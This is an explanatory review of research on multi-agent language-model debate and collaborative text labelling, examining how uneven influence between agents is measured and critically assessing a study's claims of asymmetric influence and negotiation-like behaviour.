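# Uneven influence and negotiation-like behaviour among language models working together without assigned roles

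## How language models discuss a task without assigned roles

A large language model is a program that continues a given text. Several models, or several copies of one, can work on the same task, read one another's output and revise their answers in response. Researchers usually call this multi-agent debate, although much of it is more like colleagues exchanging drafts. Each agent is one language model with its own prompt (the text it receives before it writes) and its own turns. The other agents in the same discussion are its peers.

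Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, gave debate its usual form. Copies of a ChatGPT model answered a question separately, read each other's answers and answered again. With three agents and two rounds, accuracy on short arithmetic expressions was about 82 per cent, against 67 for a single agent and 69 for a majority vote. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, found smaller gains with three fairly small open models. Debate beat a vote on the agents' first answers by about one percentage point in two of the models and had no distinguishable advantage in the third. All three agents also agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after reconsidering alone.

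Most of this research examines whether the group's answer improves, rather than which agents influence the others. Some agents influence a group more than others do, even when nobody told them to lead. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer, 2025) reported "asymmetric influence patterns" and "negotiation-like behaviors" among models that were labelling text together without role prompts. These findings raise three questions: which agents influence which others, what makes the influence uneven when nobody assigned roles, and whether an agent's proposals and concessions show that it has a goal or only that it writes the way people write in meetings.

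### One discussion, step by step

Du and colleagues include a puzzle about a cube among their examples. Each face has a positive integer on it, and each corner has the product of the numbers on the three faces that meet there. The eight corner numbers add up to 1001. The task is to find the sum of the numbers on the faces, and the options are 18, 13, 1001 and 31.

A controlling program sends the question to three agents separately. What an agent answers before it has read any peer is its standalone answer, and here the three standalone answers were 18, 1001 and 31. (The last is right. The corner total equals the product of the three sums of opposite faces, and 1001 is 7 × 11 × 13.)

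The program then writes a new prompt for each agent. In Batra and colleagues' version, this prompt contains the question, the agent's own last answer and the last answers of both peers. Du and colleagues introduced the peers' answers as solutions from other agents and ended the prompt with a request for "an updated response". All three agents write at the same time, so no agent sees a peer's revision until the following round. In the cube example, all three agents answered 31 this time. Two had switched from their own earlier answer to a peer's, which is called adoption, and the third had kept its answer.

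After a few rounds, the program has to turn three answers into one. Batra and colleagues took the majority answer. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes several other methods, including discussion until everyone agrees, voting for one or several candidates, and leaving the choice to a judge. In that paper's voting methods, if there is no decision by the last permitted round, the first agent's solution is used, so that agent can determine the outcome without changing any peer's answer. When the task is to write text rather than choose from a list, each agent may instead write a final version from the shared record.

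Revisions are often messier than in the cube example. Another problem from Du and colleagues asks for the total number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent answered 225, while its peer correctly answered 595. After reading the peer's solution, the first agent used its figure of 140 rubies but miscounted the emeralds and arrived at a new total, 560. It adopted 595 only in the next round. The peer, after its own review, said it agreed with "the second agent", which was itself. Counting expressions of agreement would wrongly record that statement as a concession, while counting only adopted answers would miss the first agent's move from 225 to 560, which the peer's text had clearly influenced.

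### Everything passes through the context

A model's context is the text it receives in one call. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes a language model as a function without memory that takes a prompt *p* and returns an answer *a* without changing the model's parameters. Nothing from one call carries over to the next unless someone includes it in the new prompt. A chatbot can seem to remember the start of a conversation because each new prompt includes the earlier messages.

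In a discussion, an agent receives even its own earlier opinion as labelled text, just as it receives a peer's. When Batra and colleagues put a peer's text, word for word, under the heading of the agent's own previous answer, the agent's preference shifted towards that text in all three models. Moving the text elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect.

With rare exceptions, a peer can influence an agent only through what the agent reads. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveys 151 debate designs from 141 studies. In one design, agents exchange numerical vectors instead of words, and a handful of others train the model further on past debates. About 95 per cent of the designs limit an agent's memory to the current discussion, usually by pasting earlier arguments into the prompt.

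Designers have a good deal of control over who can influence whom, because they choose what each agent reads and when. In 86 per cent of the surveyed designs agents read their peers' messages verbatim, and in about 11 per cent they read summaries. An argument left out of a summary cannot influence agents who read only the summary. In *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, Zargari Marandi (2026) had three agents forecast the effect of economic events, and varied whether each could see messages from earlier in the same round, messages from the previous round, or no peer messages. In the last condition, any agreement among the agents comes from coincidence or common training, even if their transcripts look alike.

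### What remains when nobody has a role

A role prompt is an instruction that gives an agent a position, a persona, a side or some authority, such as "you are the team leader". Motger and colleagues list many examples, including agents told to play a prosecutor or a devil's advocate, or to defend the strongest wrong answer to a question. In one experiment they cite, agents given a stubborn personality pulled the group's final value towards their own more than suggestible agents did. The personalities the experimenter assigned are enough to explain that difference in influence.

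An agent without a role prompt has no persona to maintain, no side to defend and no rank. It usually has no private stake either, such as a seller's secret reserve price. Of the surveyed discussion designs, 54 per cent specify no persona beyond the general task prompt, though their agents may still have functions such as judge or moderator.

However, Van Duijn and colleagues point out that even open-ended simulations contain design choices that influence the outcome. These choices can be as small as a name. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026), agents received a two-line prompt with a nickname and a list of the other nicknames, then planned a small project together. Two other models coded every message for behaviours such as agreeing or taking the lead. The different models' behaviour profiles had an average similarity of 0.56, where 1 would mean the same mix of behaviours.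 Replacing the nicknames with the models' real names raised the figure to 0.77. Deleting both lines raised it to 0.89, about as uniform as a group of copies of one model. Removing only the list of peers made no measurable difference. The study shows that names can affect how models behave, but it cannot establish which models influenced others because it counts behaviours rather than changed answers.

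Turn order is another difference that remains between agents when no roles are assigned. In 42 per cent of the surveyed designs, agents speak one after another, so the first speaker in a round writes before its peers and the last has read all their contributions. Early contributions may anchor later ones, yet Motger and colleagues found that experimenters rarely control for order.

Most designs use self-play, in which copies of one model discuss the task, and a bit over a quarter use mixed play, in which different models do. Some studies use both. Mixed play introduces differences in skill, style and assertiveness that aren't specified in any prompt. Copies of one model can also disagree, because each answer is sampled with some randomness, and one copy may happen to start with the better argument.

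Finally, companies train these models to be helpful assistants. Du and colleagues found their agents "agreeable" and suspected that this training was the reason. Prompts that made the agents hold on to their own solutions more firmly led to longer debates and better final answers, so the wording of the request to reconsider also affects how much an agent yields. Uneven influence in a discussion without roles has many possible causes, and they are difficult to tell apart.

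### What counts as influence

Influence, in the sense needed here, is the difference that a peer's message makes to what an agent says or answers, compared with the same agent not having read it. For a particular answer *y*, the influence of peer *j* on agent *i* is

$$P(i \text{ answers } y \mid \text{with } j\text{'s message}) - P(i \text{ answers } y \mid \text{without it}),$$

with everything else in the context held the same. Suppose an agent that first answered 18 would reach 31 in 30 runs out of 100 by thinking again alone, and in 90 out of 100 after reading a peer. The peer's influence is then 60 points, not 90. A single transcript shows one run under one condition, and the subtraction needs both.

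Batra and colleagues followed groups whose agents disagreed at the start. After twelve rounds of exchange, between 94 and 99 per cent of the groups were unanimous, but so were about 36 per cent of the groups in a matched reflection control, where agents reconsidered just as often without reading their peers' responses. The correction for agreement reached without peer influence is therefore substantial. Influence is asymmetric, or uneven, when one agent changes another more than the other changes it, so establishing asymmetry requires measuring each agent's effect on the other against such a control.

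A peer's message can change an agent's wording, its answer, or the group's decision, and a change in one need not accompany a change in the others. In Zargari Marandi's experiment, which separates wording from answers, convergence (agents' outputs becoming more alike over the rounds) was easier to find in the wording. Under every form of exchange, agents that read their peers' messages ended up sharing more vocabulary than agents that read none. Their numerical forecasts converged significantly more than in the no-contact condition only when a judge model also reordered the speakers and silenced the weakest one. The models were small and the events few, so the experiment may have missed a modest effect on the forecasts.

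An agent can also change its answer without changing the majority answer, as when two of three agents agree and the third joins them. This is the usual case. Batra and colleagues found that, among groups that began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, 73 to 83 per cent settled on the answer that two agents had held from the start.

To measure wording, researchers commonly turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places the text as a point in a space with many dimensions. Van Duijn and colleagues explain the idea with word counts. "Cherry" often occurs near "pie" and seldom near "computer", and the same goes for "strawberry", so the two words get lists that point in a similar direction. Cosine similarity scores how close two directions are:

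$$\cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}.$$

For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24/25, or 0.96. Arrows pointing in the same direction score 1 and perpendicular arrows score 0, whatever their lengths. The formula works on any list of numbers, and the profile similarities that El Kandoussi reports are also cosines, computed from coded behaviours instead of text. On text, the score is a poor guide to whether answers agree, because "the chest holds 595 gems" and "the chest holds 560 gems" are nearly the same sentence but give different answers. The cosine of *a* with *b* also equals that of *b* with *a*, so the score alone cannot show which agent moved towards the other.

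In a negotiation, parties with partly conflicting interests make offers and concessions to reach a deal. Agents looking for a common label for a text can produce proposals, counter-proposals, concessions and blended wordings without any conflict of interest, so "negotiation-like behaviour" is the more cautious term. Saying that an agent has a goal is a stronger claim, because a goal is a stable disposition to bring about a certain outcome, by different means when circumstances change. An agent that repeats its label for three rounds until its peers adopt it may have such a disposition, or it may be reproducing its last answer because that answer is in its context. The transcript would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to stop repetition from getting the label accepted and see whether the agent tries another way.

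## The annotation experiment that reported uneven influence

Social scientists who study interviews or online comments often begin by giving each passage a short thematic label, called a code. In deductive coding they choose labels from a fixed list, while in inductive coding they develop the labels from the material. Parfenova, Marfurt and colleagues (2025), in *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding*, give the example of an interviewee who said a device was "usually always with me" because it was in a smartphone. The quotation was labelled "Mobility", but "Convenience" would also have been defensible, which is one reason human coders often work in teams. For most of the paper's dataset, three to five people labelled each quotation separately and then talked until they agreed.

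The claims of uneven influence and negotiation-like behaviour come from an experiment in which Parfenova and colleagues gave groups of language models the same kind of work, inductive coding. This task suits a study of influence because agents can keep rewording a label for as long as the discussion lasts. It is less suited to testing whether the influence improved the labels, because the researchers had no correct labels to compare with.

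### Five models and 500 contested comments

The experiment used 500 English-language comments from a public dataset on online toxicity. Each comment had at least 100 words, and human annotators had disagreed strongly about it. The models were Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma and Mistral. Groups of two consisted of the two Llama models, groups of three added DeepSeek-R1, and groups of five included all the models. All the discussions were therefore mixed play, and changing the group size also changed which models took part.

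Each agent first wrote a label on its own. Over the next one to five rounds, the agents took turns refining their labels, and then each wrote a final label based on the whole shared history. After every turn before that last step, the agent summarised its message in one sentence, and these summaries served as the group's shared memory.

Three group sizes, five lengths and 500 discussions for each combination make 7,500 discussions. An agent in a discussion of *R* rounds writes *R* + 2 labels, so the total number of contributions is

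$$500 \times (2+3+5) \times (3+4+5+6+7) = 125{,}000,$$

which matches the size that Parfenova and colleagues report.

The experiment used five task prompts in rotation, ranging from a textbook definition of a code to a casual question. Two of them asked the agent to answer as a social scientist, which is a persona, so the claim that the agents had no role prompts needs a small qualification. But every agent in a discussion received the same prompt, so the persona cannot by itself explain why one agent influenced the group more than another.

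### Shared wording increased, but not steadily

The main measure of convergence was ROUGE, a family of scores for how much wording two texts share. ROUGE-1 counts single words in common and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has *s* words and the texts have *m* and *n*, a common version of the score is

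$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2s}{m+n}.$$

The labels "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes" and "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes in Media" share a sequence of three words, so their ROUGE score is 6/8, or 0.75. "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes" and "Challenging Stereotypical Portrayals" mean almost the same thing but score only 0.33. In *Measuring What Matters*, Parfenova and Pfeffer themselves list the limitations of ROUGE among the problems they set out to address in inductive coding.

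The table gives the average ROUGE-L between the agents' labels at the end of one-round and five-round discussions.

| Task prompt | 2 agents, 1 → 5 rounds | 3 agents, 1 → 5 rounds | 5 agents, 1 → 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Definition of a code, then a request for one | 0.77 → 0.69 | 0.69 → 0.76 | 0.62 → 0.71 |
| 2. Main idea as a short thematic code | 0.47 → 0.53 | 0.60 → 0.69 | 0.52 → 0.60 |
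| 3. Summary from a social scientist's perspective | 0.36 → 0.41 | 0.28 → 0.40 | 0.28 → 0.33 |
| 4. Main idea in just a few words | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.69 → 0.64 | 0.52 → 0.60 |
| 5. The code a social scientist would give | 0.55 → 0.59 | 0.44 → 0.54 | 0.35 → 0.40 |

In 13 of the 15 combinations, agents shared more wording after five rounds than after one, though the difference was negligible with prompt 4 and two agents. Parfenova and colleagues write that the scores "steadily increase over successive rounds" in all configurations, but their end-of-discussion averages rise with each added round in only one combination, prompt 5 with three agents. These averages come from separate sets of discussions of different lengths. With prompt 1 and two agents, the averages for discussions of one to five rounds were 0.77, 0.51, 0.63, 0.78 and 0.69. In nine combinations, the five-round discussions ended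 with less shared wording than the four-round ones.

The task prompt made much more difference than the length of the discussion. In groups of five, going from one round to five raised the averages by between 0.05 and 0.09, while the averages for prompts 1 and 3 differed by 0.37 after five rounds. Each average probably comes from about 100 discussions and is given without a margin of error. If the prompts rotated in step with the comments, each prompt was used with a different set of a hundred comments, which could account for part of the gap.

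### Two discussions from first label to last

Parfenova and colleagues print labels from two discussions among five agents, one in which they say peer interaction did harm and one in which they say it helped.

| Agent | A comment about urban compassion | A comment about women in media |
|---|---|---|
| Maverick | Criticizing Enabling Culture | Challenging Sexist Stereotypes |
| Llama 3.3 | Compassionate Condemnation | Challenging Stereotypical Portrayals |
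| DeepSeek | Critique of Ineffective Urban Compassion | Challenging Sexist Stereotypes |
| Gemma | Compassion Fatigue & Blaming Policy | Gendered Representation in Mining Media |
| Mistral | Misguided Compassion | Challenging Media Stereotypes: Independent Women vs. Sexualized Roles |
| All five at the end | Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue & Policy Critique | Challenging Sexist Stereotypes in Media |

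In the compassion discussion, the models began with five different readings of a comment and ended with one. The final label mostly blends Gemma's and DeepSeek's first labels, which together contain every word of it except "Exasperated". It leaves out Maverick's idea of an enabling culture and Mistral's judgement that the compassion was misguided. The researchers call this semantic flattening and consider the result less nuanced than the starting points. The group did lose nuance by settling on one reading, but the final label is longer than any of the first ones and keeps both of Gemma's themes.

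The media discussion ended with a short, clear label that the researchers count as an improvement. But it lost Gemma's point that the comment concerned mining and Mistral's point about a contrast between independent women and sexualised roles. A researcher studying the mining industry might regard this as flattening too. Shared wording increased in both discussions, so ROUGE cannot distinguish the good outcome from the bad one, and the distinction rests on the researchers' judgement.

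Independent evidence suggests that agreement is a poor sign of quality in this kind of work. Kim and Mitchell (2026), in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, had two agents apply fixed labels to texts from education, law, sociology and medicine, and discuss their disagreements. Accuracy was higher where debates were intense and unresolved. Their task was deductive and had known answers, so the result may not carry over directly.

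The size of the convergence in the two printed discussions is also hard to reproduce. Parfenova and colleagues report that ROUGE-L rose by 0.61 in the compassion discussion and 0.45 in the media one. Five identical labels score 1 against each other. By the formula above, the first labels average about 0.08 in the compassion discussion and 0.27 in the media one, so the rises should be about 0.92 and 0.73. Perhaps the researchers scored whole messages rather than the labels alone.

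A more serious gap is that the annotation experiment had no run without interaction, comparable to Batra and colleagues' reflection control. Maverick and DeepSeek wrote exactly the same label for the media comment before either had read anything from a peer, so some agreement occurs without influence. Without such a run, that agreement cannot be subtracted from the total. The procedure also asked every agent for a concluding label based on the shared history, which encourages convergence even without persuasion.

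Even so, five different models would hardly arrive separately at wording as specific as "Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue & Policy Critique", so it must have spread through the shared summaries. Together with the general rise in ROUGE, this is strong evidence that the agents' wording converged through discussion, although the experiment cannot show how much of the convergence their peers caused.

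### The fall in intrinsic dimension

Parfenova and colleagues turned the labels into embeddings, pooled those from all agents at each round, and estimated the pool's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a set of points varies. A sheet of paper rolled into a scroll takes up three dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is two, because two numbers are enough to locate any point on it. The researchers interpret a lower intrinsic dimension as a narrower range of meanings.

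They used a method that Facco, d’Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For every point, the method takes the distance to the nearest other point, *r*₁, and the distance to the second nearest, *r*₂, and computes the ratio *μ* = *r*₂/*r*₁. In many dimensions, a slightly larger distance opens up a lot of extra room, so the second neighbour is usually only a little farther away than the first. In few dimensions the gap tends to be wider. If points are spread evenly in the neighbourhood, the share of points with a ratio of at most *μ* is

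$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d},$$

where *d* is the intrinsic dimension. The method finds the *d* that best fits the observed ratios.

| Group | First labels | Final labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents | 13.55 | 13.11 | −0.44 |
| 3 agents | 7.94 | 0.64 | −7.30 |
| 5 agents | 7.66 | 0.42 | −7.24 |

In the groups of three and five, intrinsic dimension fell most steeply after the first exchange. Average cosine similarity rose only slightly over the same discussions, and the researchers conclude that intrinsic dimension captures a deeper compression of meaning than shared wording does.

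A simpler explanation is that the labels were becoming near-duplicates. Setting *F* to one half in the formula gives a median ratio of 2^(1/*d*). At a dimension of 7.66, the second neighbour of a typical label is about 9 per cent farther away than the first. At 0.42, it is more than five times as far. A dimension below one, less than that of a line, is hard to interpret as a range of meanings, but it makes sense if many labels have a near-duplicate written by a peer and most other labels, which belong to other comments, are much farther away.

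Facco and colleagues found that a few points with very large ratios pulled the estimate down to 6.05 for an artificial dataset with 20 dimensions. When they discarded the tenth of the points with the largest ratios, the estimate rose to 22.16.

Exact duplicates are a worse problem, because the method's ratio would require dividing by the distance between them, which is zero. Denti (2021), in *intRinsic*, a guide to software that includes this method, explains that it cannot handle identical points. Denti's software deletes duplicates and issues a warning. Parfenova and colleagues do not explain what they did with identical labels, which complete convergence produces. For the compassion discussion they report a drop in estimated dimension from 6.10 to 1.07, but the five final labels are the same, and no dimension can be estimated from them alone.

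The starting values are another reason for caution. Before any agent had read another's output, the two-agent pool was at 13.55 and the three-agent pool at 7.94, so that difference must come from which models were in the pool and how many labels each comment had. The two-agent value also barely changed, although most of those pairs shared more wording after five rounds than after one. The fall in the larger groups is further evidence that labels became more alike, but it is weak evidence of anything deeper and doesn't show which agent influenced which.

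### The ranking of influential models

For that, the researchers computed an influence matrix for each round. Each entry compares the label that agent *i* wrote in round *t* with the label that agent *j* wrote one round earlier:

$$M_t(i,j) = \cos\big(\mathbf{e}(c_i^{\,t}),\ \mathbf{e}(c_j^{\,t-1})\big),$$

where **e**(*c*) is the embedding of a label. When *i* and *j* are the same agent, the entry measures how far the agent repeated itself. Otherwise a high value is supposed to mean that *j* influenced *i*. Because of the time lag, the entry for Gemma following Llama 3.3 can differ from the entry for Llama 3.3 following Gemma, which is how the matrix can register asymmetry at all.

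Parfenova and colleagues describe the matrices in several places, and the descriptions differ.

| Part of the paper | Gemma | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results, early rounds | Anchor | Not mentioned | Anchor |
| Results, middle rounds | Influenced by Llama 3.3 | Growing source of influence | Increasingly absorbs peers' content |
| Discussion | Stable anchor | Stable anchor | Absorbs peers' framing |
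| Caption to the matrices | Not listed as a source | Consistent source | Consistent source |

DeepSeek could start as an anchor and later become an absorber, but then it would not be a consistent source throughout. The discussion section calls Gemma a stable anchor, yet Gemma follows Llama 3.3 in the middle rounds. Only Llama 3.3 is described fairly consistently, and even then only from mid-discussion onward. In the compassion example, Llama 3.3's first label contributed none of the exact words in the final label, though a single case is weak evidence about an average.

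A more basic limitation of the matrix is that lagged similarity does not measure whether one model affected another. Maverick and DeepSeek began the media discussion with the same label. If both had kept it, each would have received a perfect score for influencing the other.

The paper is also unclear about what each agent had read when it wrote. According to the method description, agents speak in a fixed sequence and each summary becomes context for the responses that follow, but in the printed algorithm every agent in a round reads only the summaries from the previous round. The researchers randomised the starting speaker for each discussion but kept the order within rounds fixed, according to the limitations section. If later speakers did read earlier ones in the same round, a matrix that covers only the previous round misses that influence, and part of an apparent difference between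 models could be due to their position in the speaking order.

The paper is also inconsistent about the end of the discussions. In the results section, the largest ROUGE gains come between the second-to-last and last rounds, but in the limitations, the researchers write that they saw no spike in the final round after randomising the order. Some of the reported results may therefore come from runs with a fixed starter.

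DeepSeek's position is especially uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Parfenova and colleagues deliberately left this text in the data. They mention its effect only on their confidence score, but it could affect other measures too. An agent that goes through every peer's proposal before choosing a label produces text that resembles all of them. If any of that text entered the matrix, DeepSeek would look like an absorber whatever label it finally chose. The reasoning text could also explain two other results. DeepSeek had the most variable code stability, a measure of how much of an output stays unchanged between rounds, yet it was one of the two models with the highest similarity in vocabulary between rounds. Long passages of reasoning rarely repeat exactly, but they tend to reuse many of the same words.

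The paper defines code stability inconsistently, as both the proportion of outputs identical to the previous ones and the proportion of words retained. If an agent changes "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes" to "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes in Media", its stability is zero by the first definition but 100% by the second, because it kept every original word.

### Assertive language and influence

The researchers suggest that the uneven influence resembles human groups, in which clarity and apparent confidence can drive agreement. They estimated confidence by counting words. A list of 65 certainty expressions includes "clearly" and "must", and a list of 70 hedges includes "might" and "perhaps". The score is

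$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\text{certainty expressions} - \text{hedges}}{\text{total words or word pieces}}.$$

Parfenova and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures how assertive the language sounds, not how certain the model is. "This is clearly misguided" scores 1/4, and "This seems clearly misguided" scores zero. A bare label such as "Misguided Compassion" also scores zero, so the result depends on what else an agent writes around its label.

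All five models sounded more assertive as the discussions went on. Mistral was the most assertive and DeepSeek the most hesitant, possibly because of its reasoning text. These results don't fit well with the proposed explanation that confident language produced influence. The researchers never name Mistral as an anchor, and they single it out as one of the models that Llama 3.3 influenced most. DeepSeek, which hedged most, appears as a source of influence in two of the four descriptions of the matrices.

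Plots of opinion against confidence don't settle the question. The researchers reduced each message's embedding to a single number, which they treat as its opinion. In the text they describe later rounds as more concentrated, but in the caption to the plots they describe later patterns as "more dispersed and overlapping". Since the messages concern 500 different comments, the number may also reflect a comment's topic more than an agent's stance on it.

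The evidence doesn't support ranking the five models by influence. They differ in style and skill, so they could well have unequal effects on a group, and Llama 3.3 is a reasonable candidate for a strong influence. The version that Parfenova and colleagues published in the proceedings of the BlackboxNLP workshop in November 2025 has the same numbers and inconsistencies as the preprint, and the publisher's record lists no correction.

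### The missing evidence of negotiation

The abstract mentions "negotiation-like behaviors", but the paper reports no results on them. Parfenova and colleagues did not code the messages for offers, counter-proposals or concessions. *Tracing Coordination Dynamics in Multi-Turn LLM Discussions*, a version of the study at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, has the same abstract, so the repeated claim adds no evidence.

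The researchers' measurements would look much the same if the agents had bargained, copied one another or found a peer's label better than their own. The compassion label is the best candidate for a compromise because it combines Gemma's wording with DeepSeek's. But the printed excerpt contains only the first and last labels, so it does not show who proposed the blend, whether anyone objected, or whether either agent gave up something it had defended. An agent could produce the same blend by following the instruction to write a conclusion from the shared history.

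Kim and Mitchell showed that the missing analysis is feasible by comparing how their two coding agents and human coders behaved in discussion. The agents acknowledged each other's views and proposed alternatives, much as people do, but were worse at asking clarifying questions and drawing on personal experience. Parfenova and colleagues' agents may well have made similar proposals and acknowledgements, but calling these negotiation is an interpretation that the published measurements do not test.

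## Estimating influence from transcripts

Researchers often have only transcripts from which to estimate who influenced whom. A transcript does not show what an agent would have said without reading its peer's messages. Some methods make no estimate of this, while others use the answers that agents gave alone, the predictions of another language model, or an assumption about how agents combine opinions.

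### Similarity to a peer's previous text

The simplest method is lagged similarity, which Parfenova and colleagues used for their influence matrix. Agent A's apparent influence on agent B is the average cosine similarity between B's text in each round and A's text one round earlier. Swapping A and B gives B's apparent influence on A, and the agent with the higher score appears to lead.

This method has no substitute for the missing comparison, which can reverse a ranking. The numbers in this table are invented.

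| | B's text against A's previous text | A's text against B's previous text |
|---|---|---|
| In the discussion | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| In runs where neither read the other | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Excess | 0.02 | 0.15 |

B had the greater influence, although A appears to lead in the discussion. Reading A's messages raised the similarity of B's text to A's from 0.78 to 0.80, while reading B's messages raised the similarity of A's text to B's from 0.45 to 0.60. A score of 0.78 leaves less room for an increase than 0.45, but B's influence was also greater as a share of the room available, at about 27 per cent compared with about 9 per cent for A's.

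The similarity that two agents would show without contact can differ between the two directions. Suppose both agents tend to refine a label through the same steps, from "stereotypes" to "media stereotypes" to "sexist stereotypes in media", and A is always one step ahead. B's text in each round then matches A's text from the round before, even though A has not influenced B, while A's text is two steps ahead of B's previous text.

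Agents can also become much more alike without any contact. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, had groups of 25 agents discuss contested topics for ten rounds. They also had the same agents continue from the same first messages while rereading only their own text. A separate model scored each message from strongly against to strongly for. In the runs without contact, the variance of these scores fell by 44 per cent on average. The discussing groups ended with even less variance in 98 of 108 comparisons, so peers did have an effect. However, comparing only the first and last rounds of the discussions would wrongly attribute the entire fall in variance to peer influence. The agents had personas and the researchers measured stances, not wording, so the 44 per cent figure may not apply to a labelling task.

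Lagged similarity also misses influence that pushes agents apart. If an agent finds a fault in a peer's label and writes something quite different as a result, the peer has influenced it, but the similarity score goes down. In larger groups, several peers may have written nearly the same thing in the previous round. The agent's next text then resembles all of them, and each receives a high score even though only one may have influenced the agent.

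### Whose answer prevails

Counting answers avoids most of the problems with wording. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) formed teams from one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The agents answered multiple-choice questions in turn for four rounds, and the majority of their final answers became the team's answer. Each model had also answered the same questions alone. These standalone answers matter because only the first agent to speak gives its opening answer without having read a peer's.

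Let *a*_S be the stronger model's standalone answer, *a*_W the weaker side's, and *a*_F the team's final answer. Among the questions on which *a*_S and *a*_W differ, the stronger side's score is

$$I_S = \frac{N(a_F = a_S)}{N(a_F = a_S) + N(a_F = a_W)},$$

where *N* counts questions. The weaker side's score is the remainder, so the two always add up to 100 per cent. Xu and colleagues used the score to compare speaking orders.

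Suppose a team discusses 100 questions and the two sides give the same standalone answer to 50 of them. The team settles on the stronger side's answer to 27 of the other 50, on the weaker side's answer to 18, and on an answer that neither side gave at first to 5. The stronger side scores 27/45, or 60 per cent, and the weaker side scores 18/45, or 40 per cent. The calculation leaves out the 5 questions that ended on a third answer and all 50 without initial disagreement, even those on which the discussion moved everyone to a new answer. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, about 45 per cent of questions remained after these exclusions.

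Dropping third answers is reasonable for multiple-choice questions, where they are uncommon and hard to attribute, but in open-ended work it could remove most of the data. It would exclude both labelling discussions that Parfenova and colleagues print, because no agent's first label is identical to the final one. A score that requires one winner can't represent a blend such as the compassion label, and dividing the credit would require someone to judge how much of the label came from each agent.

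A side can also score well without influencing anyone. If the two weaker agents keep their shared standalone answer for all four rounds and the stronger agent keeps its own, the weaker side wins by two votes to one and the question counts fully towards its score. The score measures whose answer won. That depends on persuasion, but also on how many agents start with each answer and how reluctant they are to change it. Because the score is zero-sum, a team whose members often change one another's answers and a team whose members never do could both produce 60 and 40.

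Comparing against standalone answers improves on lagged similarity, but a standalone answer records only an agent's first attempt. A four-round discussion gives the agent several more chances to consider the question. If the weaker agents would have corrected their own mistakes on a second reading, the comparison wrongly attributes those corrections to the stronger agent.

### How well a peer's words predict an agent's next ones

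A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) uses these probabilities to estimate influence. Its measure, semantic transfer entropy, is how much better a model predicts what speaker X writes next when it is given what speaker Y wrote earlier.

The calculation starts with a complete transcript and a separate model that did not take part in the conversation. This measuring model first processes the transcript normally, and the researchers record the probability it assigned to each token in X's message. They then repeat the calculation while blocking attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier text, between X's message and Y's recent messages. Everything else remains in place. The measure compares the two sets of probabilities:

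$$\text{STE}_{Y\to X} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{p(X \mid X^-, Y^-, Z^-)}{p(X \mid X^-, Z^-)}\right].$$

Here *X* is the message to predict and *n* is its length in tokens. *X*⁻ is what the same speaker wrote before, *Y*⁻ is what the peer wrote, and *Z*⁻ is what everyone else wrote. 𝔼 is the average over messages. The result is in bits per token. If including *Y*⁻ raises a token's probability from 1/8 to 1/2, that token contributes two bits.

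This method improves on lagged similarity by including X's own history. If X has been writing about media stereotypes since the beginning, the measuring model can predict more of the same without Y's messages, so Y gets little credit for it. The second calculation thus stands in for a run in which X had not read Y. But it still uses text that X wrote after reading Y, so it doesn't show what X would have written otherwise.

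Goodall and colleagues applied the measure to 300 online chats in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. Semantic transfer entropy averaged 1.70 bits per token from persuader to listener and 0.05 in the other direction. This means that access to the persuader's words typically made each token of the listener's reply about three times as probable, while access to the listener's words made each token of the persuader's reply about 4 per cent more probable. The persuader's figure was higher in 98 per cent of the chats, and two other measuring models gave the same pattern. One of them produced averages of 2.61 and 0.12 bits, so scores from different measuring models are not directly comparable.

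However, the score was not reliably related to whether the persuader succeeded. When the researchers used it with personality traits and other factors to predict who donated, its estimated effect was close to zero. With all three measuring models, the correlations were also weak and not statistically significant. Goodall and colleagues consider the donation records poorly suited to correlation because 61 per cent of donations did not change, so they may have missed a modest connection. Even so, the large difference in measured influence found in nearly every chat did not lead to a visible difference in decisions.

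A message can shape the reply without changing the listener's mind. If a persuader asks whether someone has heard of a charity, "No, I haven't heard of it" becomes a very predictable reply, but the listener has not decided anything about donating. A moving personal story may change someone's mind while giving few clues to the wording of the next message. In the charity chats, scores were lower when the persuader told a personal story. The researchers suggest that such stories are self-contained and do little to help predict the reply, but they add that this does not make them ineffective.

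Language models show a similar gap between what they write and what they choose. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had committees of two or three models discuss opinion questions, and assigned a friendly, neutral or hostile tone to each turn. Between 71 and 96 per cent of replies reported strong agreement with the peer under friendly instructions, compared with between 10 and 19 per cent under hostile ones. Yet the option each agent chose at its last turn matched its initial choice in at least 92 per cent of cases. A measure based on predicting text would probably register the large change in how the agents replied, even though few changed their answers.

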